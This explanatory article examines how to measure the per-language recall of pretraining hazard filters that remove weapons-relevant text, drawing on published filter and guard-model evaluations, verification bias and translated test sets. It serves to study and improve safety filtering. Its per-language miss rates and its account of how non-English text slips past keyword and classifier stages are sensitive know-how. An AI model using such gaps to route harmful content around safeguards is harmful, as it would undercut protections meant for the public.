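# Measuring how much weapons-relevant text a training-data filter misses in each language, without native expert annotators

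## What filter recall means, and why it is hard to know for each language

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining data, the text on which it first learns to predict the next word. Most of this text comes from the web, and the rest includes scientific papers, encyclopedias, books and computer code. It can contain hundreds of millions of documents in many languages. A few of those documents could help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, and some AI developers remove them before training. They do this with a hazard filter, which can be a list of keywords, a trained classifier, or both. A target document is one that meets the filter's written definition of what should be removed. The filter's recall is the share of all target documents that it removes.

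Recall is hard to estimate even in English. There is hardly any direct evidence for other languages, partly because developers have tested their published filters mostly in English, and partly because there are few native expert annotators, who read the language fluently and can also judge whether a text is weapons-relevant. Much of what we can say therefore comes from similar problems, such as searching for relevant documents in lawsuits.

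### How a hazard filter works

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail a filter built for an English web corpus of about 410 million documents. The filter targets biology texts that serve as a fairly harmless stand-in for real bioweapons knowledge. The first stage is a list of 6,178 technical terms. Documents that contain fewer than two of them, about 92% of the corpus, go straight into training. The rest go to a classifier, a small language model fine-tuned on labelled examples, which gives each chunk of a document a score between 0 and 1. The filter removes the document if any chunk scores above a threshold.

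Lowering the threshold makes the filter remove more target documents, but also more harmless ones. O'Brien and colleagues set theirs at 0.0105, which removed about 5% of the documents in the final phase of training; at 0.5 the figure was 2.02%. They preferred removing too many documents to missing too many. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed between 3% and 50% of the training text. They found that even a poor classifier can make an effective filter if the threshold is low enough and the model large enough, but the resulting model also did worse on everything else.

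Both stages can fail in another language. A term list drawn from English papers will match Latin species names and some product codes in a Vietnamese paper, but probably not much else, and a document that matches fewer than two terms never reaches the classifier. If the keyword stage catches only 10% of the target documents in a language, the whole filter can catch at most 10%, however good the classifier is. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, make the same point about document review in lawsuits, where three successive stages with 70% recall each together find only 34% of the relevant documents.

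O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier only on English, and they suspect this is why it wrongly flagged translation exercises. For example, it removed a set of English–French sentence pairs about vector graphics and drought monitoring. This error let no dangerous text through, but it suggests that a score of 0.0105 may not mean the same thing for text that isn't in English.

### Recall, precision, prevalence and elusion

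Suppose a language has 10,000,000 documents in the corpus, of which 1,000 are target documents. The filter removes 2,000 documents, and 800 of those are target documents.

| | Target documents | Harmless documents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 800 | 1,200 | 2,000 |
| Kept | 200 | 9,997,800 | 9,998,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 10,000,000 |

All the basic quantities come from this table. The kept documents are the ones that the filter lets through into training.

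- Recall is 800 out of 1,000, or 80%. The miss rate is one minus that, 20%.
- Precision is the share of removed documents that are target documents: 800 out of 2,000, or 40%.
- Prevalence is the share of target documents in the whole collection: 1,000 out of 10,000,000, or one in 10,000.
- The elusion rate is the share of kept documents that are target documents: 200 out of 9,998,000, or about one in 50,000.

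Precision is easier to check than recall. Someone who can judge the texts reads a few hundred of the 2,000 removed documents and counts how many were removed correctly. To measure recall, the same person also has to account for the 200 relevant documents left among the nearly ten million kept. At a minute per document, reading all the kept documents would take one person about 83 working years, and a random sample of a few thousand would most likely contain none of the 200. O'Brien and colleagues looked through samples of what their filter had removed and found many false alarms. They did not measure the filter's performance on the actual training corpus because labelling that much data was too hard.

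High precision does not imply high recall, though people often treat it as if it did. Grossman and Cormack recount a 1985 study in which lawyers and paralegals searched a collection of documents about a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones. On average they had found 20%. Of the documents they did find, 79% were relevant, which is presumably why they thought the searches had succeeded. A litigation archive is very different from a training corpus, but the same mistake applies to filtering. A reviewer who sees that most removals were correct still doesn't know how much weapons-relevant text the filter missed.

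The elusion rate can also mislead, because it looks tiny whether or not the filter works. Grossman and Cormack give the example of a review that finds no relevant documents. If 1% of the collection is relevant, this review has an elusion rate of 1%, which could be presented as a good result. In the invented language, a filter that removed nothing would have an elusion rate of 0.01%. It would also classify more documents correctly than the real filter does (9,999,000 against 9,998,600), because it would raise no false alarms.

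What the elusion rate is good for is working out recall, once the size of both piles is known:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{precision} \times \text{removed}}{\text{precision} \times \text{removed} + \text{elusion rate} \times \text{kept}}$$

With the numbers above, the numerator is 800 and the second term of the denominator is 200, so recall is 80%. If the removed pile stays the same but the elusion rate is 0.02% instead of 0.002%, the filter has missed about 2,000 documents and its recall is 29%. The difference between these elusion rates separates a decent filter from a bad one, but both rates look like zero to anyone skimming a modest sample.

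Whether 80% recall is good enough depends on how much a model learns from the 200 documents that got through, and the evidence on this is indirect. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to keep it from learning Spanish by filtering out the Spanish stories. They then let a varying share of those stories through, which they equate with a classifier's miss rate. The benefit of filtering fell quickly when even a few stories got past. Similarly, Rathi and Radford flipped some of their classifier's labels at random and found that the first few errors did the most damage. Neither experiment matches this case closely, because a model learns Spanish from every Spanish story but may learn very little from a target document, and random flips produce false alarms as well as misses. Still, neither gives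 much support to the idea that a filter with 80% recall provides 80% of the protection of a perfect one.

### One figure for the whole corpus

A single recall figure for a multilingual corpus is an average of the recall in each language, weighted by that language's share of all the target documents. If the example also includes English, with 100,000 target documents and a recall of 98%, the two languages together have 101,000 target documents.

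| Recall in the invented language | Target documents removed, both languages | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 98,800 | 97.8% |
| 5% | 98,050 | 97.1% |
| 0% | 98,000 | 97.0% |

A language with 1% of the target documents cannot change overall recall by more than one percentage point, even if the filter goes from working reasonably well in that language to not working at all. Any realistic estimate of overall recall would have an error margin wider than that.

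*Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, a brief published in July 2026 by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends reporting results by language, and by dialect or script where relevant, rather than combining them into one aggregate score. The brief covers evaluations in which testers put questions to a model and grade its answers, not the filters that clean its training data. The advice also applies to filters, because an average can hide a poor result in one language in both cases.

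The weights are also unknown. Computing them requires knowing the prevalence of target documents in each language, which is about as hard to measure as recall. A language's share of the corpus is a poor substitute, because two languages can be equally common on the web while one has a large scientific literature online and the other has mostly news and shopping.

### What counts as a target document

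The set of 1,000 target documents assumed so far depends on how "weapons-relevant" is defined, and changing the definition changes the numbers a great deal.

Suppose the 1,000 target documents all contain clearly usable weapons-relevant detail, and a wider definition adds 3,000 borderline texts, such as advanced virology papers with an obvious medical purpose. Suppose also that 900 of the 1,200 "harmless" documents the filter removed were borderline ones. Under the wider definition, the same filter has caught 1,700 of 4,000 target documents, so its recall drops from 80% to 42.5% and its precision rises from 40% to 85%.

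O'Brien and colleagues leaned towards a broad definition of their target. They instructed the language model that labelled part of their data to count borderline texts as targets, and to lean the same way on technical text about COVID. They redacted the criteria in the published version, and they say they did not try to settle where the line between acceptable and unacceptable text should run. Instead, they based their target on an existing public test of biothreat-related knowledge and the papers that came with it. That is reasonable for an experiment, but it means that their filter's recall applies only to that target, and a figure of 80% reported elsewhere may refer to a quite different one.

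Rathi and Radford raise a problem that careful drafting cannot remove. Their classifier looks for text related to a topic, but a developer wants to remove text that makes the model more capable. Some text on the topic teaches the model nothing useful, and some text that does teach it shows no obvious sign of the topic. A filter could therefore have perfect recall for on-topic text and still miss some of the text that makes the model more capable.

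The definition of weapons-relevant text can also vary in practice between languages. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a model's answer that would be low-risk elsewhere may give an attacker real help in a country with weak controls on access to biological materials. If that is true of answers, it is plausibly true of documents, so two conscientious annotators in different countries could apply the same written definition and label similar documents differently. A comparison of recall between their languages would then partly reflect the difference in how they applied the definition.

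### Documents, tokens or pieces of knowledge

Recall also depends on whether one counts documents or tokens, the words and fragments of words that make up a model's input. Counting documents suits a filter that removes whole documents, but a model can learn from short passages in otherwise harmless text. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, an early language model from 2019. A search for French documents in its training data would have found nothing to remove, because the documents were in English. But occasionally one quoted a sentence of French, and users could get basic French out of the model as a result.

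In their experiments with their biggest models, removing individual medical tokens set the model back on medical text as much as cutting its training compute by a factor of more than 7,000. For removing whole documents, the factor was about 30. These experiments used English medical text, so the numbers do not carry over to weapons-relevant text in other languages. But harmful material in those languages can very likely also sit in small pieces inside ordinary documents.

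In the invented language, suppose each of the 800 removed documents contains 500 tokens of weapons-relevant material, and each of the 200 missed documents is a long thesis containing 2,000. The filter has removed 400,000 of these tokens and missed 400,000. Its recall is 80% by document but 50% by token.

Recall by distinct pieces of knowledge can differ again, because a piece is gone only when every document that contains it is gone. If each piece appears in one document, recall by knowledge is 80%, the same as before. If each appears in ten documents, and the filter misses each document independently with a probability of 20%, the chance that it removes all ten is 0.8^10, or about 11%. The other 89% of the pieces survive in at least one document. Real misses are not independent, so recall by knowledge could be higher or lower than this. For example, if all 200 missed documents are copies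 of one magazine article, the filter may have removed nearly everything that mattered.

This last unit is arguably the one that a developer cares about, but it is also the hardest to count, because someone would have to decide what one "piece" is, and the same piece can appear in several languages. A procedure that the filter removed from every English page is still in the training data if a single page in the invented language describes it, and a model trained on both languages may be able to use it in either. Poor recall in a small language can therefore let through information that the filter caught in all the others. Most published work still counts documents, because documents are what people can label.

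### Who could label the documents

With enough native expert annotators, much of this would be the routine work of writing down a definition, choosing a unit, and having people read the text. The Frontier Model Forum gives the clearest account of why these annotators are so scarce. That account is again about testing models, so what follows about filters is partly extrapolation.

The first obstacle is that each language needs people with both deep knowledge of the relevant science and native fluency. The Forum considers fluency necessary but not sufficient. A fluent reader without the science cannot tell a routine vaccine protocol from a worrying one, and a virologist who reads the protocol in machine translation does not know what the translation left out. The Forum lists training people in both skills as a future task, which suggests that few people have both now. There are more than 7,000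 spoken languages, and most multilingual safety benchmarks cover between 10 and 20.

According to the Forum, test prompts and the technical content behind them may also fall under US export rules (the International Traffic in Arms Regulations and the Export Administration Regulations) or their equivalents elsewhere, which limit who may see, handle and review the material across jurisdictions. This complicates multilingual work because the people who read a language best often live in another country and are citizens of it. Whether the same rules would apply to a public web page is a separate legal question, and the restrictions may well be looser.

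Information hazard, the risk that the text itself helps someone do harm, further limits who can label it. Each extra language involves more translators, machine translation services and annotation platforms, and the Forum warns that these may not have been vetted for such content. A developer cannot simply upload the candidate texts to a commercial labelling service, as it would for almost any other multilingual labels.

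A labelled file of a language's 1,000 target documents, sorted out from ten million, could help someone looking for weapons information, even though a single page from a web crawl seems less sensitive than test questions that experts wrote to probe for dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues withheld their filtered-out data as a precaution, even though their target was only a stand-in. Because the criteria are redacted, an outside expert in Hanoi or Tashkent who wanted to measure that filter's recall in Vietnamese or Uzbek could not label documents to the same definition without first getting access to it.

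The Forum suggests organising evaluations in tiers, with full coverage for a few high-priority languages, basic coverage for some more, and a safety floor plus some targeted research for languages with few resources. If developers checked filters the same way, most of the world's languages would still have no native expert annotators.

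## What developers have published about their filters

Three research groups have published the most detailed tests. Each group tested a hazard filter, or a filter for a harmless stand-in topic, before using it on training data, and all three worked with English text. One group reports 98% recall for a keyword list. The other two report F1, which combines recall and precision. Companies that release large models have mostly published less, and the best results by language come from a filter for personal information rather than hazards.

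### A keyword list with 98% recall

O'Brien and colleagues drew their keywords from the biology papers that accompany WMDP, the public test of biothreat-related knowledge on which they had based their target. The collection has 24,453 papers that contain such knowledge and 66,360 on general biology. The researchers gave a language model 15,231 papers from the first group and asked it for scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. The model then checked each term for relevance to biorisk, and the researchers dropped terms that were too common in general biology.

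For the test, they held back 2,444 other target papers. They also had a smaller model rewrite papers as lectures, exams or articles, which brought the total to 9,782 target documents. They then added 12,884 harmless documents. The list flagged 98.02% of the target documents, so it missed about 194.

This is a good result for papers of this kind. But the test papers came from the same collection as the keywords, so they cover the same viruses and laboratory methods in the same vocabulary, and even a lecture based on a virology paper will probably name the virus. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the collection consists almost entirely of scientific papers, and that a classifier trained on it may do worse on other kinds of text. The rewrites were one of their remedies, but they can't show how well the keyword list would work on a forum post that uses everyday names, or on a paper in Vietnamese.

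To make the test more like the web, the researchers added 7,664 web documents labelled by a language model. Recall rose slightly, to 98.21%, but this does little to confirm the earlier result. The web documents came from a set of about 75,000 that the keyword list had already flagged, so recall could hardly have fallen. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages, so some are approximate.

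| Test documents | Target documents | Of these, flagged | Harmless documents | Of these, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers and rewrites | 9,782 | 9,588 | 12,884 | 6,860 |
| Web documents | 1,027 | 1,027 | 6,637 | 6,637 |

The list flagged every web document in the test, harmless or not. Its recall on them is 100% by construction.

This is verification bias, which arises when someone checks only, or mainly, the cases that a test has flagged. It is a familiar problem in medicine. If only patients with a positive scan have a biopsy, the cancers that the scan missed are never counted, and the scan looks more accurate than it is. In the invented language of the previous section, a researcher who labelled only the removed documents would find 800 target documents, all of them removed, and report a recall of 100% when the true figure is 80%.

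The list let through 91.58% of the pretraining documents, about 375 million, and nobody labelled any of them for the test, so the size of the bias is unknown. Among the 75,000 flagged web documents, the model labelled 11.4% as target documents. If that share holds for all 34.5 million documents that the list flagged, the list caught about 3.9 million target documents by the model's broad definition. The share seems typical, because the second-stage classifier removed about the same number of documents at a threshold of 0.5. The list's recall on the web depends on how many target documents were among the 375 million it let through.

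| Target documents among those let through | Number missed | Recall of the list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 37,500 | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 375,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 3.75 million | 51% |

The case in the last row is unlikely for English, because it is hard to write at length about virology without using two of the 6,178 technical terms on the keyword list. But the published test would have given the same 98% in all three cases. O'Brien and colleagues conclude from the test that their filter probably catches the vast majority of target documents. That may well be true, but for web text the support for it comes from the plausibility of the keyword list, not from the test.

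The figure also covers only the first stage. The researchers describe the training and threshold of the classifier that reads the flagged documents, but don't give its recall in that description. They note that adding this stage reduces false alarms but increases misses, so the two stages together must have lower recall than the list alone.

### Testing on synthetic documents

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), from an Anthropic team, studies real CBRN content rather than a stand-in. The team had no labelled documents, so they generated some with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A version trained to be helpful without refusing wrote the harmful documents by answering questions from WMDP. The ordinary version wrote the harmless ones by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam for language models.

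The team tried six kinds of classifier. In order of the compute they needed, these ranged from a list of hazardous names to Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompted with a written definition of forbidden content. Another classifier used a "canary" model trained on harmful text, and flagged a document if the canary predicted its words much better than an ordinary model did.

The team scored all but the list of names by F1, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

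$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest F1, at 0.96. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, came second with 0.94. Because F1 combines precision and recall, a score of 0.96 is compatible with any recall from 92% to 100%, and 0.94 with any recall from 89% to 100%.

F1 also does not carry over from a test set to a corpus, because precision depends on how common target documents are. Suppose a classifier catches 94% of target documents and wrongly flags 6% of harmless ones. On a test set with equal numbers of the two, its F1 is 0.94. In the invented language, which has 1,000 target documents among ten million, it would flag 940 target documents and about 600,000 harmless ones, a precision below 0.2%. A developer who did not want to lose 6% of the language's documents would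 have to raise the threshold, which would lower recall by an amount that cannot be calculated from the F1 score.

Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over the whole corpus would have cost too much, so the team used the small fine-tuned model as their main filter. They also tried combining it with either the list of names or the prompted classifier. They then trained models on the filtered data and tested what the models knew. Adding the list made no consistent difference. Adding the prompted classifier, which had the best F1, made filtering worse, as the trained model scored slightly higher on hazardous questions.

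Chen and colleagues found this somewhat surprising. They suggest that real pretraining documents differ from the synthetic ones, and that a prompt may not capture such a nuanced definition of harm. There may also be simpler reasons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was judging text that versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written, which was probably easier than judging web text. And if the prompted classifier acted as a second check, so that the filter removed a document only when both steps flagged it, adding it could only lower recall at a given threshold. The classifiers' ranking on synthetic documents did not hold in training, even though the test was in English, where synthetic text should be most realistic.

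The team also read samples of what the filter had flagged in the corpus and found that they matched the content the team wanted to remove. This is evidence of precision, but it can't show how much the filter missed, because the samples contained only flagged documents. The web documents in O'Brien's test have the same limitation.

The chosen filter lowered a model's accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing alone gives 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's gain over guessing, without a significant loss on the harmless tests. This does not imply a recall of 33%, because the remaining two thirds could come from documents the filter missed, from ordinary biology that helps with some of the questions, or from answers that are easy to guess. The study reports no results by language.

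### Choosing the threshold

Rathi and Radford avoided some of these problems by testing their classifiers on real web documents, chosen regardless of whether a classifier had flagged them. The document classifier reached an F1 of 0.941 and the token classifier 0.894. However, their target was medicine, which is far more common on the web than weapons-relevant text and much easier to recognise. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, also supplied the labels for the document classifier, so that classifier's score measures its agreement with the model and counts any errors they share as correct.

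For most of their experiments, Rathi and Radford set the threshold where F1 was highest on held-out web text. They considered this the fairest way to trade precision against recall, and for comparing one kind of filtering with another it is. It is a poor rule for a hazard filter. Take a test set with 1,000 target documents and two possible thresholds:

| | Recall | Precision | F1 | Target documents missed |
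|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold | 94% | 94% | 0.94 | 60 |
| Lower threshold | 99% | 85% | 0.91 | 10 |

The higher threshold has the better F1 score, although it misses six times as many target documents as the lower one. A developer who worries more about misses than about losing harmless text should prefer the lower threshold. Rathi and Radford strongly prioritised reducing misses over keeping harmless text in their experiment with poor classifiers.

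To choose a threshold, Chen and colleagues compared models trained with different ones. They highlighted 0.939, which lowered the score on hazardous questions without significantly harming performance elsewhere. This threshold isn't comparable to the 0.0105 that O'Brien and colleagues used, because different classifiers spread their scores differently.

The distribution of a classifier's scores can also differ between languages. If the classifier tends to score Turkish documents lower than English documents on the same subject, a threshold that worked in English will miss more weapons-relevant text in Turkish, and the developer would need labelled Turkish documents to correct the threshold.

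### What model developers disclose

According to Rathi and Radford, most leading developers filter their training data for safety in some basic way. Developers usually publish few details. OpenAI's model card for *gpt-oss*, two models whose weights anyone can download, describes the hazard filter in one sentence. OpenAI reused the CBRN filters from GPT-4o, an earlier model, and concentrated on hazardous biosecurity knowledge. If the GPT-4o filters were weak in some language, the filter for the newer models presumably was too.

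*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), a study of how dangerous the same models could become in the wrong hands, reports that OpenAI also cut several biology datasets to about half their size. A random cut affects recall because it removes documents regardless of how the filter classified them. If a filter catches 80% of the target documents in a dataset and the developer then drops a random half of what is left, only 10% of the target documents remain. A random cut would work equally well in any language, provided that the developer had found the biology datasets in that language.

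More recent documents are no more specific. The training data section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions filtering to reduce personal information, but no hazard filter. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which follows an EU template, describes more than ten trillion tokens of multilingual text, with strong English coverage and substantial amounts in the EU's official languages. It mentions safety filtering, and for illegal content it lists keyword rules, classifiers and matching against known files. It gives no accuracy figures for any of these methods in any language.

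In some cases there may be no hazard filter to measure. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. The report's section on safety filtering covers duplicates, personal data and sexual or otherwise unsuitable content, but detection tailored to individual harms is deferred to future training runs.

In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, attributed the silence to competition and worries about copyright. She said companies like OpenAI and Anthropic could afford such research, but "they are incredibly secretive". Developers also have a respectable reason to withhold some results, since an attacker could use a table of the languages in which a filter fails to decide where to look. That reason applies much less to a test's method or the number of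 languages it covered.

### A filter with results by language

OpenAI has published results by language for a different kind of filter. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that marks names, phone numbers, passwords and other personal information so that a developer can remove them, for instance from training data. Recall here is the share of personal items the filter marks.

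On a public benchmark in six European languages, recall ran from 93.7% in Dutch to 96.9% in French, with English at 96.5%. For other languages, the team had language models write two sets of test texts, each with about 800 to 1,200 examples per language. One set resembled the benchmark. The other consisted of simple sentences that name the kind of item before giving it, such as "This is my home landline number" followed by the number. The table shows some of the results.

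| Language | Recall on benchmark-like texts | Recall on simple sentences |
|---|---|---|
| English | not tested | 95.6% |
| Portuguese | 93.1% | 76.0% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 92.1% | 78.6% |
| Indonesian | 89.7% | 71.8% |
| Korean | 88.7% | 82.1% |
| Turkish | 88.3% | 71.5% |
| Modern Standard Arabic | 85.6% | 71.9% |
| Hausa | 80.1% | not tested |

Recall clearly differed between languages, and an overall average would have hidden the result for Hausa. But the choice of test set mattered at least as much. In all eleven languages that appear in both sets, recall was 7 to 18 percentage points lower on the simple sentences. The ranking also changed enough that someone who saw results from only one set would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which languages need work. Indonesian fell from third of the eleven on the first set to tenth on the second, while Korean rose from sixth to first.

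The same thing happens within English. The filter found 86.3% of the items when the sentence named the kind of item before giving it, 70.5% when the explanation came afterwards, and 58.4% when there was no explanation.

De Bourcy and colleagues give English a recall of 86.3% here but 95.6% in their comparison across languages, apparently on the same set of 1,181 examples. They do not explain the difference, but they may have counted tokens in one case and whole items in the other. The eleven other languages average 76% on these examples, so the gap between them and English is about 20 points using the 95.6% figure and about 10 using the 86.3% figure.

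The team could test so many languages because it used a model to generate the text and its labels together. When a model writes a Hausa sentence around a given phone number, nobody has to read Hausa to know where the number is. This method is harder to use for weapons-relevant text, because a whole document has to contain usable technical detail and someone has to confirm that it does. It also creates a new hazardous document in Hausa. Chen and colleagues did something similar in English, with the mismatch between test and training described earlier. In a language that the generating model writes less well, the synthetic text would probably be even less like what people publish.

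De Bourcy and colleagues also tried to correct labelling errors in the public benchmark. They used another language model to check for a missing label wherever the filter had marked something that the benchmark had not. This check found about 10,000 missing labels, and human reviewers agreed with all 100 of the decisions they examined. The correction raised precision from 94.0% to 96.8% but recall only from 98.0% to 98.1%, as one would expect, because the check covered only items that the filter had marked. Names that both the benchmark and the filter had missed were not rechecked, so they still do not count as misses.

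The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy of their automated content moderation for each official language of the EU. This duty covers what users post, not what developers train on, and the Act does not require the indicator to be recall. A platform could instead report how often appeals overturn its removals. That measures precision, and the figure could look excellent in a language where the system misses most of what it should catch. Even so, the Act requires more than the EU's form for training data, which requires only a general description of the measures taken to remove illegal content.

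## Translated test sets

Experts who can recognise weapons-relevant text mostly work in English. To build a translated test set, researchers have these experts label English documents, then translate the documents and assume that the labels still apply. This is probably the cheapest way to get labelled text in many languages. Hardly anyone has published such a test of a hazard filter, so most of the evidence here comes from classifiers for other tasks, such as screening chatbot requests, sorting voice commands and classifying the text of privacy policies.

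### How a paired test works

In *Enabling Multilingual Privacy Policy Audits*, Moran, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) faced the same shortage of annotators. They tested whether a language model could take privacy policies in all 24 official EU languages and list the kinds of personal data that each policy mentions collecting. They would have needed legal experts fluent in each language to annotate the policies directly. Instead, they took two collections of policies that experts had already annotated in English, translated them with the European Commission's translation service, and kept the English labels. A lawyer checked some of the translations. The team then gave the model every version with the same instructions and compared its answers with the labels.

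A developer could test a hazard filter in the same way. Suppose the developer has 400 English target documents and a Swahili translation of each. If the filter removes 380 of the English versions and 300 of the Swahili ones, its recall is 95% in English and 75% in Swahili. Because the documents are paired, the developer can also compare the results for each pair.

| | Removed in Swahili | Missed in Swahili | Total |
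|---|---|---|---|
| Removed in English | 295 | 85 | 380 |
| Missed in English | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 300 | 100 | 400 |

Translation cost the filter 85 documents and gained it 5, a net loss of 80 out of 400, or 20 percentage points. If *b* is the number of pairs lost, *c* the number gained and *n* the number of pairs, the standard error of the drop is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{1}{400}\sqrt{90 - 16} \approx 0.0215$$

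This gives a 95% interval of about 16 to 24 points. Two unrelated sets of 400 documents would give a slightly wider interval, about 15 to 25. The Swahili set might also contain harder documents.

The developer can also use the pairs to diagnose the misses, without anyone reading Swahili, by looking up which stage of the filter lost each of the 85 documents. If 60 of them contained fewer than two terms from the keyword list, the classifier never scored those 60, and the list needs Swahili terms. If the classifier scored them just under the threshold, Swahili may need a lower threshold.

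The test set should include translated harmless documents too. Without them, a filter that removed everything in Swahili would score 100%.

The method assumes that the English label is still correct for the translation and that the translated documents resemble the target documents in the actual corpus. The interval of 16 to 24 points reflects only the chance involved in which 400 documents the developer had, and doesn't include any error that would arise if either assumption were wrong.

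### What translated tests have found

Moran and colleagues found almost no difference between languages. On website policies, F1 ranged from 0.908 in Irish to 0.939 in English and French. On app policies, it ranged from 0.912 in Estonian to 0.931 in Romanian, slightly above the English score. A cheaper open-weight model did nearly as well on the website policies. So a classifier can perform almost as well in other languages as in English, even in one as small as Irish.

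This was a fairly easy case, though. The classifier was GPT-4o, which is far too expensive to run over a whole training corpus. It read each policy in full, and it often had several chances to detect a topic such as location data, because a single passage mentioning it was enough for the policy to count. A hazard filter is usually a much smaller model, and part of it may be a list of English words.

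Small classifiers have performed less evenly. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard model, which screens users' requests before they reach a chatbot. Its developers tested it on PolyGuardPrompts, a public benchmark in 17 languages, made up mostly of machine translations from English that people checked. The benchmark includes only one Indic language, Hindi, and one Southeast Asian language, Thai. The results below are for the smaller of the model's two versions.

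| Language or group | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.3% | 22.1% |
| European | 1.0% | 16.2% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 1.4% | 22.5% |
| Arabic | 2.0% | 22.9% |
| Hindi | 5.8% | 68.5% |
| Thai | 8.7% | 62.7% |

The guard's low miss rates overstate how well it works in Hindi and Thai, where it also flagged about two thirds of the harmless requests. Its high recall in those languages comes partly from flagging most requests. A hazard filter that behaved like this would delete most of the Hindi text in the corpus, so the developer would have to raise the threshold for Hindi, which would lower recall.

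A later guard from the same company shows that recall can be low when false alarms are rarer. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026) tests a model that reads a chatbot's answers instead of users' requests. Across the 17 languages, the model flagged 6.1% of harmless answers. It missed 4.6% of harmful answers in English and 22.2% in Hindi, or about 13 and about 60 of the benchmark's roughly 280 harmful answers in each language. The miss rate on fresh Hindi text could well be higher, because the team built some of the training data from the model's failures on this benchmark.

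Both guards had already seen these languages in training. The first guard's developers trained it on translations into 46 languages, including all those in the test. They held back 10% to 70% of the records in each language, but never a whole language. The results are therefore weak evidence about a filter trained only on English, like that of O'Brien and colleagues. The closest evidence is in *HaloGuard 1.0*, which mentions, without giving figures, that the miss rate in early tests was much higher for translated harmful requests than for English ones. When the team then added translations of harmful requests but not of harmless ones, the guard learned to treat any non-Latin script as a warning sign, and rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe.

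### Whether the label survives translation

When a filter catches a document in English and misses its translation, the filter may have failed, or the translation may have lost whatever made the document a target. In *Where Privacy Risk Lives in English-Source Multilingual RAG*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) used a language model to translate English requests for private information into four other languages, and the same model to decide which requests to block. It blocked every English request and nearly all the Chinese, German and Arabic ones, but only about three quarters of the Swahili ones. This gap may reflect poor translation rather than a large loss of recall, because many of the translations were short stubs that may no longer have asked for anything private. Translating the Swahili back into English before judging it did not help, as one would expect if the first translation had already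 lost the request.

A second model blocked nearly everything in all five languages, which suggests the first model was at fault after all. But neither model was tested on harmless requests, so the second may block any request, harmful or not. The Swahili result is also based on requests about only 100 documents. Li and colleagues say they cannot separate the possible causes, and they propose repeating the test with an independent translator and requests from native speakers.

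Translation errors that remove dangerous content make a filter look worse than it is. In the invented Swahili test, suppose 30 of the 85 lost documents no longer contained dangerous content because they were badly translated. The filter was then right to keep them. It removed 300 of the 370 translations that are still target documents, so its recall on them is 81% instead of 75%.

They are also more likely with hazardous text than with privacy policies, because language models often refuse to translate harmful material or tone it down. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that translators typically refused 5% to 20% of the harmful records in each language, and more in low-resource languages. A check for English refusal phrases missed one refusal written in Swahili, which entered the data as a harmless example. One service's Yoruba output often collapsed into repeated words. Translators presumably refuse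 the most explicit documents most often, so the remaining ones may be milder, and harder to catch, than the original English set.

Errors in translating technical terms can be harder to spot. The English word "culture" can mean a colony of bacteria or the customs of a people, but the Swahili word *utamaduni* covers only the customs. A translator that used *utamaduni* for the bacteria would produce a sentence that no Swahili-speaking biologist would write, and a classifier might not recognise the topic.

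The usual check is back-translation, in which a second system translates the text back into English and someone compares the result with the original. It catches missing paragraphs and reversed meanings, but it would miss this mistake, because *utamaduni* comes back as "culture". Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give a real example in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*. They translated a classifier's instructions, rather than its inputs, into 50 languages, and an automatic back-translation check gave the translations an average of 4.71 out of 5 for keeping the meaning. But when language models reviewed the Swahili version directly, two reviews judged 9 and 8 of its 80 phrases wrong and about 20 more imprecise. All three instructions about alarms used *alama*, which means a mark.

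Correcting the Swahili made little difference. The share of requests that the classifier handled on its own rose by 1.3 points, with an interval from about −5 to +7. The back-translation scores also did not predict where translated instructions changed the classifier's behaviour. On one of the three systems tested, Mongolian lost the most, but its back-translation ranked only 14th of 50 for drift from the English. So a classifier may treat a translation differently from the original even when the back-translation score is good, and a mistranslation does not always matter.

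Automatic quality scores have a different weakness, which is that they vary with the type of text. Moran and colleagues compared the Commission's service with GPT-4o to choose between them. The Commission's service was clearly better on EU legal texts, perhaps because it was trained on similar documents, but the two were about equal on general text. A translator's score on general text is therefore weak evidence of how well it translates a laboratory protocol, and few languages have professionally translated protocols to compare with.

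The remaining option is to have fluent readers check the translations. In the privacy study, one lawyer read five policies in French, German and Croatian, and found passages that the translation service had left untranslated in German and Croatian. The team fixed these but did not check the other 20 languages this way. A fluent reader without scientific training could do the same for a hazard test set and look up doubtful terms in a local textbook.

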